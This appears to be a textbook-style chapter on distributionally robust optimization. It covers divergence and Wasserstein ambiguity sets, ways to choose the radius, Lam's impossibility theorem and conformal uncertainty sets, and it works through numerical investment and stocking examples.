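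### Divergence sets

A divergence set is centered on the data. The empirical distribution gives each of n observations a probability of 1/n. Another distribution gives them probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>, and its divergence from the empirical one is

D = (1/n) Σ φ(np<sub>i</sub>),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The set contains all distributions with D at most r, the radius. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(t) = t log t − t + 1, and the chi-squared divergence uses φ(t) = ½(t − 1)<sup>2</sup>. Some texts leave out the ½.

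For a Kullback–Leibler set, the dual problem has a single variable α. If f<sub>i</sub> is the decision's value on observation i, the worst-case expected value is

max<sub>α>0</sub> [−αr − α log((1/n) Σ exp(−f<sub>i</sub>/α))].

The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(−f<sub>i</sub>/α), so bad outcomes gain weight and good ones lose it.

Suppose a decision earned 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four days, an average of 5. In a chi-squared set of radius 0.025, the worst-case weights are 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175, which lower the expected profit to 4.5. A Kullback–Leibler set of the same radius gives nearly the same weights and an expected profit of 4.50.

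Neither set allows for a day with a profit of 0, because no such day is in the data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) calls this a well-known shortcoming of such sets. If a power line has never failed in the records, every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler set around those records gives failure a probability of zero. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) therefore prefers Wasserstein sets for such rare events. Some divergences do allow for unseen outcomes. For example, a total variation set of radius r allows up to a fraction r of the probability to move anywhere, including to outcomes that aren't in the data.

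*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) points out that a Kullback–Leibler set around the data can never contain the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. The worst-case value can still be a valid confidence bound. Kuhn and colleagues report Henry Lam's result that, when data are plentiful, sets defined by the same divergence in the opposite direction give the tightest valid bound on expected loss if their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

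### Why a small divergence set penalizes variance

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, give a short derivation for the chi-squared set. Write f̄ for the average of the f<sub>i</sub> and s<sup>2</sup> for their variance, and let the radius be ρ/n. Define u<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> − 1/n, the change in each weight. These changes sum to zero, and the radius limits the sum of their squares to 2ρ/n<sup>2</sup>. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

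Σ p<sub>i</sub>f<sub>i</sub> = f̄ + Σ u<sub>i</sub>(f<sub>i</sub> − f̄) ≥ f̄ − √(2ρ/n<sup>2</sup>) √(ns<sup>2</sup>) = f̄ − √(2ρ) · s/√n.

The two sides are equal when each u<sub>i</sub> is proportional to f̄ − f<sub>i</sub>. The resulting weights are valid as long as none is negative, which holds exactly when no f<sub>i</sub> exceeds the average by more than s√(n/2ρ).

Because s/√n is the standard error of the decision's average value, the set lowers each modeled value by √(2ρ) standard errors. The reduction is largest for decisions with the noisiest estimates. In the four-day example, ρ is 0.1 and the standard error is 1.12, so the reduction is 0.45 × 1.12 = 0.5.

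Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version with a penalty instead of a fixed radius. It evaluates a decision by

min<sub>Q</sub> (E<sub>Q</sub>[f] + D(Q)/δ),

where a larger δ means more caution. By the inequality above, a distribution at divergence D can lower the expected value by at most s√(2D). The minimum of −s√(2D) + D/δ is at D = δ<sup>2</sup>s<sup>2</sup>/2, which gives

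f̄ − δs<sup>2</sup>/2.

So a fixed radius subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, while a penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance. The same formulas hold approximately for other smooth divergences, including Kullback–Leibler, when the set is small and δ is replaced by δ/φ''(1).

An analyst could subtract the standard deviation directly, but Duchi and Namkoong note that this usually makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may get stuck at a poor solution. The distributionally robust version stays convex if the original problem was.

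Subtracting the standard deviation can also lead an analyst to reject a decision that never earned less than the alternative and sometimes earned more. Suppose one decision earns 0 on each of 100 days, while another earns 0 on 99 days and 1,000 on the remaining day. The second has an average of 10 and a standard error of 9.95. Subtracting two standard errors gives −9.9, which ranks it below the first. The chi-squared set with ρ = 2 reduces the weight of the 1,000 day to zero but cannot make it negative, so the second decision has a worst-case value of 0 and ties with the first.

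### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it is moved. For example, moving 10% of the probability from a demand of 100 to a demand of 150 takes 0.1 × 50 = 5 units of work.

A transport plan between two distributions is a joint distribution of two random quantities, ξ and ξ′, where ξ follows the first distribution and ξ′ follows the second. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average of ‖ξ − ξ′‖ over all such plans, where the norm ‖·‖ is a measure of length chosen by the analyst. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of its center, which is usually the empirical distribution of the data.

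Unlike reweighting, a Wasserstein ball allows profits that never occurred in the data. For the four days with profits of 2, 4, 6 and 8, changing the worst day's profit from 2 to 0 moves a quarter of the probability by 2. The resulting distribution is therefore at a distance of 0.5 from the original and lies in a ball of radius 0.5. The ball also contains continuous distributions, so with a suitable radius it can contain the true one with high probability.

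The dual puts a price λ on each unit of work:

max<sub>λ≥0</sub> [−λε + (1/n) Σ min<sub>ξ</sub> (f(x, ξ) + λ‖ξ − ξ<sub>i</sub>‖)].

For a given penalty rate, the inner minimum is reached by moving each observation ξ<sub>i</sub> to the point where the loss of value minus the penalty for the move is greatest. Any penalty rate gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, and the best rate makes the bound exact under mild conditions.

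The best earlier method searched for a solution to a nonconvex problem and could miss the optimum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used the dual to turn many such problems into finite convex ones, and some into linear programs. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, states the same dual for any discrete center, so an analyst can put the ball around a model's forecast instead of the raw data. The guarantee then holds only if the radius is large enough to cover the forecast's errors.

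Some problems still require a lot of computation. For a risk-averse investor, the exact formulation in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hsieh and Gan, 2026) can need 2<sup>n</sup> constraints per observation, where n is the number of assets. Hsieh and Gan replaced the investor's curved utility function with a set of tangent lines, which gives a linear program with a known limit on the error. This method handled up to 1,000 assets.

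### Why a Wasserstein ball penalizes the norm of the decision

Suppose the objective is linear, so that f(x, ξ) = x<sup>T</sup>ξ, as when x divides a budget among projects with returns ξ. Then only the mean of the distribution matters. Within a ball of radius ε, the mean can move by at most ε, because it moves no farther than the probability moves on average. Shifting every outcome by the same vector d of length ε moves the mean by exactly ε.

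With ordinary Euclidean length, the most harmful shift points directly against x and lowers the value by ε‖x‖. If ξ can take any value, the worst-case expected value is therefore

x<sup>T</sup>μ̂ − ε‖x‖.

With any other norm, the penalty uses the "dual" norm, which is the largest value of x<sup>T</sup>d over all shifts d of length 1.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn extend this to any convex loss function. The worst-case expected loss is then the average loss over the data plus ε times the steepest slope of the loss.

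If that slope is the same for every decision, the ball doesn't change which decision is best. In the shop example, one unit less demand lowers profit by at most 10, whatever the order. If the model places no limits on demand, a ball of radius 3 therefore lowers the guaranteed profit of every order by 30, and the best order is still the one sample average approximation would choose. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this may explain why sample average approximation does surprisingly well on such problems.

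### The three-project example

A Euclidean Wasserstein ball around the estimates changes the investor's objective to

10x<sub>A</sub> + 12x<sub>B</sub> + 14x<sub>C</sub> − ε√(x<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + x<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + x<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>).

When all the money is in C, a little more in C adds 14 − ε per unit and a little in B adds 12. The investor therefore keeps everything in C until the radius ε reaches 2. Beyond that, each project's share is proportional to the amount by which its estimate exceeds a threshold λ, and projects below the threshold get nothing. The squares of these excesses add up to ε<sup>2</sup>.

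At radius 4, only B and C are above the threshold:

(12 − λ)<sup>2</sup> + (14 − λ)<sup>2</sup> = 16.

The solution is λ = 10.35, which puts 1.65/(1.65 + 3.65) = 31% of the budget in B and 69% in C. Project A, which has the highest posterior mean, gets nothing until the radius exceeds 4.47. As the radius grows further, the three shares approach one third each, because an equal split has the smallest norm. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this limit for a broad class of portfolio problems.

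The ball spreads the money because concentrating it increases the norm, but it does not account for C's estimate being eight times as noisy as A's. A larger radius does not solve this. The squares of the three standard errors add up to 81, so a typical combined error has length 9, and even with a radius of 9, C gets the largest share.

The remedy is to measure each project's movement in units of its own standard error. The length of a shift d becomes

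√(d<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + d<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>/16 + d<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>/64),

so moving C's return by 8 takes as much work as moving A's by 1. The dual norm turns the penalty into

ε√(x<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> + 16x<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> + 64x<sub>C</sub><sup>2</sup>),

the same penalty as for the ellipsoid in robust optimization. A typical combined error now has length √3 ≈ 1.73.

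| Distance | Radius | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C | Guaranteed value | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 8.74 |
| Euclidean | 4 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 10.35 | 8.96 |
| Euclidean | 9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 7.07 | 9.18 |
| Rescaled | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10.80 | 9.16 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 9.47 | 9.63 |
| Rescaled | 1.73 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 8.64 | 9.70 |

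With the rescaled distance, a very large radius leads to shares in proportion to 1/s<sup>2</sup>, or 93% in A, 6% in B and 1% in C. An unsuitable distance can also make the ball useless. If the length of a shift is measured by its largest component, the penalty is ε times the sum of the shares. That sum is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every allocation and everything stays in C at any radius.

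A chi-squared set built from the data would reflect the unequal errors. If each estimate were an average of past returns, and the projects' returns were uncorrelated in the sample, the set would penalize the standard error of the whole portfolio. With ρ = ½ it would give the same split as the rescaled ball of radius 1, as long as no worst-case weight became negative. The ellipsoid in Delage and Ye's moment set also leads to this penalty. For linear objectives, the choice of family matters less than whether the set reflects how reliable each estimate is. The families differ more when the objective is curved or when the main risk is an event that the data don't include.

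### Ambiguity sets built from a Bayesian posterior

With a small ambiguity set centered on the raw estimates, the solution still puts everything in C, as the nominal solution does. An analyst with a prior can start from the posterior instead. Alexander Shapiro, Enlu Zhou and Yifan Lin assume that the data come from a known family of distributions with an unknown parameter θ. For each θ, they draw an ambiguity set around the corresponding distribution and find the worst-case expected value in that set. They then average these worst-case values over the posterior for θ.

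Charita Dellaporta and colleagues use a single set and take the worst case only once. One version of the set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members of the family, averaged over the posterior, is below some limit. Another version is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior predictive distribution, which is the average of the family's members over the posterior.

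In the three-project example, the investor can center a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius r on the posterior for the true returns. Suppose a portfolio has posterior mean m and posterior standard deviation t. Because the posterior is normal, the dual simplifies to

max<sub>α>0</sub> [m − αr − t<sup>2</sup>/2α] = m − t√(2r).

At radius zero this is shrinkage, and the investor puts everything in A. The allocation stays the same until √(2r) reaches 0.38. When √(2r) is 1, the investor puts 91% in A, 9% in B and nothing in C, for an expected return of 9.77. The prior corrects for the noisy estimates, and the radius adds protection against errors in the posterior.

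The prior itself may be wrong, so the analyst can put the ambiguity set around the prior instead. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for an investor who trades continuously and doesn't know the average growth rate of each share price. The method puts a Wasserstein ball around the prior for these growth rates and takes the worst case once, at the start. The usual robust approach takes a new worst case at every instant, which compounds the pessimism.

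In tests on simulated and real prices, this method was less pessimistic than the usual approach. When the investor could rebalance often, it also did better than a robust method that plans only one period ahead. Its drawback is time inconsistency, meaning that an investor who repeated the robust calculation halfway through might get a different plan. The method therefore assumes that the investor will keep to the original plan.

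### Maxmin expected utility

Economists also have an argument for judging a decision by the worst of several distributions, which starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins the prize. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think that red has a probability below one half in the second urn. By the same reasoning, they must think that blue does too, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

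Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler resolved the paradox in 1989 with maxmin expected utility, which evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. If the probability of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either color has a worst-case probability of 0.4, so the first urn is better for both. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses this way. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two options finds any mixture of them at least as good. Mixing can hedge, since letting a fair coin decide which color to bet on in the second urn gives a one-half chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

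The theorem supports the form of distributionally robust optimization but not any particular ambiguity set. It shows that some set of distributions represents the person's preferences, while an analyst usually builds the set from data, a distance and a radius. The theorem gives no reason to prefer a Euclidean ball to a rescaled one. Kuhn and colleagues cite experiments in which people and rhesus macaques avoided unknown odds, but this behavior does not establish whether the criterion is a good guide to decisions.

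The main objection to maxmin expected utility is that it judges each option only by the worst distribution for that option. Suppose one option has an expected utility of 1 under every distribution in the set, while another has 0.9 under one distribution and 100 under all the others. The criterion selects the first option, even if the analyst considers the unfavorable distribution barely plausible. Removing that distribution from the set would reverse the choice, so the result can depend heavily on which distributions the analyst includes.

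A Bayesian would reply that an analyst who can call some distributions barely plausible should give them small weights and average over all the distributions. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a compromise in 2005. Their model also averages, but it first applies a concave function to the expected utility under each distribution, so bad cases count for more but the worst case alone doesn't determine the choice.

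The objection is strongest when the analyst has a prior worth trusting. The investor in the three-project example has one, and every split in the table above has a lower expected return than the 9.80 from putting everything in A. The objection is weaker when nobody can defend a prior, or when the decision-maker could not survive the bad case.

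## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set and counting its cost

The radius of an ambiguity set can matter as much as its shape. With the rescaled distance in the three-project example, robust optimization puts nothing in A at a radius of 0.5 but 70% of the budget there at a radius of 1. An analyst may choose the radius to make the guaranteed value trustworthy or to get the best average performance, and these aims can require very different radii.

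The reliability of a radius is the probability, over the data sets the analyst might have drawn, that the chosen decision's true expected value is at least its guaranteed value.

### Making the set contain the true distribution

The most cautious rule makes a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The analyst takes a concentration bound, which caps the probability that the empirical distribution lies more than ε from the true one, and sets the ball's radius to the ε at which that cap is 5%. The guaranteed value then holds with at least 95% probability, whichever decision the optimizer picks.

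With N observations of m uncertain quantities, where m is at least 3, this radius shrinks only like N<sup>−1/m</sup>, because N points leave large gaps in a high-dimensional space. Most of the true distribution's probability lies roughly N<sup>−1/m</sup> from the nearest observation, so it has to move at least that far to reach one. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the radius takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as much data.

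*Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) builds the set from a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data could plausibly have come from a given distribution. The set contains every distribution that the test does not reject at the 5% level, so it contains the true one at least 95% of the time, even in small samples. For a single uncertain quantity with N data points, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepts any distribution whose cumulative probabilities stay within about 1.36/√N of the observed ones.

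### Making only the guaranteed value valid

As with an uncertainty set, the guarantee can hold even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. For a linear objective, the guaranteed value x<sup>T</sup>μ̂ − ε‖x‖ is a valid bound for every x if ε is at least the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. That distance shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension.

Rui Gao extended this faster rate to a broad class of objectives. The sampling error in the average loss and the ball's penalty are both roughly proportional to the slope of the loss. The sampling error also shrinks like 1/√N, so a radius of the same order is enough to cover it.

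The rate does not determine the radius itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) derives an explicit radius for quantile regression, which fits a line that a chosen percentage of outcomes should fall below. For the 90% quantile with 30 explanatory variables, the constant in its formula is over 18,000, so the radius would be above 180 with 10,000 observations. The paper's experiment searched only radii up to 2. An analyst who has found a good radius with 100 observations can still use the rate to update it, halving it at 400.

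The radius is simpler to choose for divergence sets. A chi-squared set of radius ρ/n subtracts √(2ρ) standard errors from the estimate. Setting ρ = 1.35 subtracts about 1.645 standard errors, which in large samples gives a 95% bound for a decision fixed in advance. The bound is also about right for the chosen decision if the problem is smooth and has one clear optimum, because the over-optimism from selection then shrinks like 1/n, faster than the standard error.

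### Making the set large enough for the best decision

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy proposed robust Wasserstein profile inference, which sets the radius by what the data reveal about the best decision:

1. Write down the condition for a decision x to be optimal, usually that the average gradient of the objective is zero.
2. Find the shortest distance from the empirical distribution to a distribution under which x meets that condition.
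3. Use a large-sample approximation to work out how this distance, calculated for the truly best decision, varies between data sets.
4. Set the radius to the 95th percentile of that distance.

For example, suppose we choose x to minimize the average of (x − ξ)<sup>2</sup>, where ξ has standard deviation σ. The best x is the true mean of ξ. The smallest change that gives the empirical distribution this mean is to shift every observation by the same amount, so the distance in step 3 is the error in the sample mean, and the radius is 1.96σ/√N.

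Such a ball has a 95% chance of containing at least one distribution for which the truly best decision is optimal. This coverage applies to the decision and not directly to its value, so the guaranteed value may not be a valid bound. Blanchet and colleagues extend the method to their investor who trades continuously, where the value depends nonlinearly on the prior.

### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

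An analyst can also choose the radius by cross-validation, keeping the candidate with the best average result. This method does not depend on unknown constants, but it optimizes only average performance, so the radius it selects may be too small for the guaranteed value to be reliable.

A bootstrap can instead be used to choose the set's size for reliability, by counting how often the guaranteed value holds on data left out of a resample. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes resampling methods as a response to the conservatism of concentration bounds.

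| Rule | How the radius shrinks | What the rule ensures | Is the guaranteed value a valid bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration bound | N<sup>−1/m</sup> for m ≥ 3 | The set contains the true distribution | Yes |
| Gao's bounds | N<sup>−1/2</sup>, apart from logarithms | The worst case covers the sampling error of every decision | Yes, sometimes with a small correction |
| Profile inference | N<sup>−1/2</sup> | The truly best decision is optimal for some distribution in the set | Not necessarily |
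| Cross-validation | Depends on the data | Good average results on held-out data | Not necessarily |
| Bootstrapped reliability | Depends on the data | The guaranteed value usually holds on held-out data | Approximately |

Zhang and colleagues simulated quantile regression with between 10 and 10,000 observations (N), running 100 trials at each size. They recorded the radius that five-fold cross-validation selected, the radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 new observations, and the smallest radius whose guarantee held in at least 95% of trials. All three shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the theory predicts, although the theoretical constant was far too large to use.

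### What a little robustness does to the mean and the variance

An analyst who doesn't need a guaranteed value may still hope that robustness will improve the decision. Gotoh and colleagues showed that when the penalty parameter δ is small, robustness lowers the variance of the outcome in proportion to δ but lowers the mean only in proportion to δ<sup>2</sup>. The penalty moves the decision by an amount proportional to δ from the sample average approximation solution, which is already close to the decision with the highest expected value. Small changes there hardly affect the mean, but they can reduce the variance because it is not at its minimum.

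In Scarf's stocking problem, the shop's most profitable order is about 125 units when demand is normally distributed. A variance penalty favors smaller orders.

| Order | Expected profit | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 716.0 | 249 |
| 120 | 714.7 | 237 |
| 115 | 710.7 | 223 |
| 110 | 703.7 | 208 |

Ordering 5 units fewer costs 0.2% of expected profit and reduces the standard deviation by 5%. Ordering 15 units fewer roughly triples the reduction, to 17%, but multiplies the cost by about nine, to 1.7%. A little robustness therefore reduces risk at low cost, but each further unit cut from the order costs more than the one before.

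### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that no such adjustment can beat sample average approximation on regret in large samples. Let Z(x) be the expected cost of decision x, and x* the best decision. Near x*, the regret of x is about

½(x − x*)<sup>T</sup>H(x − x*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Z. With n observations, sample average approximation misses x* by about w/√n, where w is a normal random vector with mean zero. An adjustment of strength λ moves the decision by a further λK, where K is a fixed direction. If λ = c/√n, then n times the regret is about

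½w<sup>T</sup>Hw + cK<sup>T</sup>Hw + ½c<sup>2</sup>K<sup>T</sup>HK.

The term ½w<sup>T</sup>Hw comes from sample average approximation alone. The constant ½c<sup>2</sup>K<sup>T</sup>HK is positive, so it raises the average regret. Since w and −w are equally likely, the term cK<sup>T</sup>Hw averages to zero for any given value of ½w<sup>T</sup>Hw and only adds variability. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both extra terms vanish and the adjustment makes no difference in the limit. If λ shrinks more slowly, the adjustment dominates the regret.

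Lam states the result as second-order stochastic dominance. For every non-decreasing convex function u, such as regret itself or its square, the average of u(regret) is at least as low with sample average approximation as with the adjusted method, up to a negligible error. Anyone who dislikes both regret and uncertainty about its size therefore has no reason to adjust.

The theorem covers penalties on the decision, ambiguity sets that shrink onto the data, and Bayesian methods. It assumes a smooth problem, independent observations from a fixed distribution, and far more observations than decision variables. Shrinkage helps in the three-project example because the investor has only one noisy estimate per project. With enough data on each project, the prior would hardly affect the choice.

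### The least pessimistic reliable estimate

Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn studied the forecast of a decision's value instead of the regret. They looked for the least pessimistic estimate whose probability of overestimating that value falls at least as fast as e<sup>−rN</sup> as the number of observations N grows.

They proved that the answer is a distributionally robust estimate. It takes the worst expected value over every distribution Q that satisfies

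Σ p̂<sub>i</sub> log(p̂<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>) ≤ r,

where p̂<sub>i</sub> is the observed frequency of outcome i and q<sub>i</sub> its probability under Q. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction from the usual set around the data, and it lets Q give some probability to outcomes that have not occurred.

The proof uses a standard result about rare events. If Q is the true distribution, the probability of seeing frequencies close to p̂ is about e<sup>−ND</sup>, where D is the sum above. Suppose an estimate ignored some Q with D below r. If Q were the true distribution, data like p̂ would occur with probability greater than e<sup>−rN</sup>, and the estimate would then be too high. A reliable estimate therefore has to account for every distribution in the set. Distributions outside the set produce such data so rarely that we can leave them out. If we ignore factors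 that change more slowly than the exponential, a 5% failure rate with 100 observations corresponds to r = 0.03.

Lam's theorem is consistent with the results of Gotoh and colleagues and of Van Parys and colleagues, because they measure different things. If the shop orders 115 units instead of 125, its regret rises by about 5. Regret compares only expected profits, so it leaves out the benefit Gotoh and colleagues describe, which is that the shop's profit varies less from day to day. If the shop has to promise its bank a certain average profit, Van Parys and colleagues' result concerns how low that promise must be, whatever the size of the order.

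The expansion by Gotoh and colleagues allows a small gain in the mean. It contains a loss proportional to δ<sup>2</sup> and an effect proportional to δ/n, which may be favorable. If the effect is a gain of aδ/n and the loss is bδ<sup>2</sup>, the net gain is largest at δ = a/(2bn), where it equals a<sup>2</sup>/(4bn<sup>2</sup>). The regret of sample average approximation is of order 1/n, so this gain disappears in Lam's limit but can matter when data are scarce.

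### When robustness improves average results

Hsieh and Gan varied the radius in a simulated portfolio problem with ten assets, where the assets with higher average returns were also riskier. They drew samples of 10, 100 and 500 days, repeated each experiment 500 times, and tried radii from 0.0001 to 1. At every sample size, expected growth started near the level of sample average approximation, rose to a peak as the radius increased, and then fell, while reliability kept rising.

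Five hundred days is a small sample for this problem, so a peak above zero at that size need not contradict Lam's theorem. The average daily returns of the two best assets differ by 0.08 percentage points, while the standard error of the difference between their sample averages is about 0.19 points.

Zhang and colleagues' simulations show that robustness can correct a small-sample bias. With 50 observations and 30 explanatory variables, ordinary quantile regression estimated an intercept of 3.2 for the 90% quantile, when the true value was 6.4. The robust version, with a radius of 1/√50, estimated 7.2. This was too high, but the loss function for this quantile penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. The robust version had the lower loss on new data.

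Hsieh and Gan also tested their method on 475 American shares and a risk-free asset from 2021 to 2025. Each month they chose a portfolio using only the previous month's daily returns. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility.

| Radius | Total gain over five years | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average approximation | 518% | 46% | 0.95 |
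| 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 0.93 |
| 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 |

The radius of 0.01 had the best return for its risk, but sample average approximation had the highest return. This is weak evidence for any particular radius because the test covers only one historical period, the return-to-risk ratios rise and fall irregularly, and the sample includes only shares with complete price records through 2025, which excludes companies that disappeared before then.

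Simulations measure reliability better, because the researcher knows the true distribution. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Bomze, De Vicente and Küçükyavuz, 2026) chooses a decision together with a limit that its random loss should not exceed at least 90% of the time. The paper computes each solution from 20 observations, tests it on 100,000 new ones, and does this for 20 different samples.

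| Radius | Average probability of staying within the limit | Share of samples that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 89.8% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 97.8% | 100% |

At a radius of 0.2, the average is almost exactly on target, but more than half of the samples miss it. An analyst has only one sample, so the last column is the one to use.

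In Bomze and colleagues' setup, each additional 0.1 of radius raises the cost limit by at least 1, and the best achievable limit is only about 8. Their conclusion that the radius should be as large as possible for good results on new data doesn't account for this increase.

### When conditions change

Lam's theorem also does not apply if the future differs from the past. In *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied ground delays, which keep planes at the departure airport when the destination will be too busy to receive them. A neural network forecast the capacity of 30 American airports, and the optimizer placed a Wasserstein ball around each forecast. For six days from 2019, the researchers simulated actual capacities below the forecast. The savings in the table are relative to a plan optimized as if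 the forecast distribution were correct.

| Target cut in capacity | Best radius | Cost saved at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00–0.03 | −0.1% to 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.03–0.06 | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| 30% | 0.04–0.09 | 7.3% to 10.9% |
| 40% | 0.05–0.10 | 9.0% to 14.2% |
| 50% | 0.07–0.10 | 10.0% to 15.6% |

The best radius grew with the size of the shift, and for the larger cuts it often reached 0.10, the highest value tested. These savings are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues picked each radius after seeing its results on the simulated capacities, whereas a planner would have to choose it without knowing how large the cut would be.

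Ordinary cross-validation and concentration bounds can't supply a radius that allows for a change in distribution, since both assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old. If the new distribution is at most a distance s from the old one, and the old one is within ε of the empirical distribution, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius s + ε around the empirical distribution contains the new one. More data will reduce ε but not s, so a planner who expects change should not let the radius shrink to zero. The planner has to estimate s from past shifts or choose it by judgment.

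### Plotting performance against reliability

An analyst can estimate what each radius costs and what it protects against from the same set of resamples:

1. Choose a range of radii, including zero.
2. Draw a few hundred bootstrap samples, each with as many observations as the original data, drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the observations.
3. For every radius, solve the problem on each bootstrap sample and record the guaranteed value and the decision's average value on the left-out observations.
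4. Average the left-out values to estimate expected performance. The share of bootstrap samples in which the left-out value is at least the guaranteed value estimates reliability.
5. Plot expected performance against reliability, with one point per radius, and drop any point that another beats on both.
6. If the decision needs a dependable forecast, pick the point with the highest expected performance among those that reach the required reliability. Otherwise pick the point with the highest expected performance.
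7. Solve the problem again on all the data with the chosen radius, and check the result on data that played no part in these steps.

The estimated reliability tends to be too low when the guaranteed value is cautious, because chance variation in the left-out observations causes some extra failures. Time-ordered data need rolling windows instead of random resampling, so that each test uses later observations than those used to make the decision.

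Gotoh and colleagues recommend a similar plot of the mean against the variance. In their examples, a radius based on a fixed confidence level such as 90% could be very conservative, while the radius with the best estimated mean often gave too little protection.

In the three-project example the prior replaces the resampling. The table uses the rescaled distance and the estimates of 10, 12 and 14.

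| Radius | Guaranteed value | Expected value under the prior | Probability of earning at least the guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 | 8.74 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10.80 | 9.16 | 18% |
| 1 | 9.47 | 9.63 | 57% |
| 1.73 | 8.64 | 9.70 | 89% |
| 2.05 | 8.31 | 9.71 | 95% |
| 2.80 | 7.56 | 9.73 | 99% |

Here robustness lowers the return the investor can promise. It does not lower the expected value, because a larger radius moves money out of C, whose estimate is the least reliable. An investor who needs 95% reliability would choose a radius of 2.05 and promise 8.31. A set with 95% coverage needs a radius of 2.80, which would lower the promise to 7.56. Putting everything in A has a higher expected value, 9.80, but the investor could promise only 8.24 with 95% reliability.

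## Building uncertainty sets with conformal prediction

The radii in the three-project example depend on the assumptions that errors are normal and that their standard errors are known. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, because it uses a model's errors on past cases to determine the size of an uncertainty set. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method, which works with any predictive model and guarantees coverage even in small samples.

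### The split conformal procedure

Write z for what the analyst knows about a case in advance, such as the day of the week, and y for the unknown quantities the optimizer needs, such as demand at each shop. The most common version of the method has six steps:

1. Split the past cases into a training set and a calibration set of n cases, and fit the predictive model on the training set only.
2. Choose a score that measures how far a forecast missed, such as the largest error among the components of y.
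3. Compute the score of every calibration case and sort the scores.
4. For coverage of 1 − α, let j be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The threshold q is the j-th smallest score, or infinity if j exceeds n.
5. For a new case, form the set of all values of y whose score is at most q.
6. Solve the robust problem over this set, using the same duality methods as for any other uncertainty set.

With 19 calibration scores and 90% coverage, j = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the three largest scores are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.8, the threshold is 2.1. With eight scores, j would be 9, so a finite threshold requires at least nine scores.

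### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the n calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if we reorder them. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Suppose there are no ties. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the j smallest with probability j/(n + 1). It is among the j smallest exactly when it does not exceed the j-th smallest calibration score, so

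P(new score ≤ q) = j/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

A score of at most q means that the true y lies in the set. Ties can only raise the probability.

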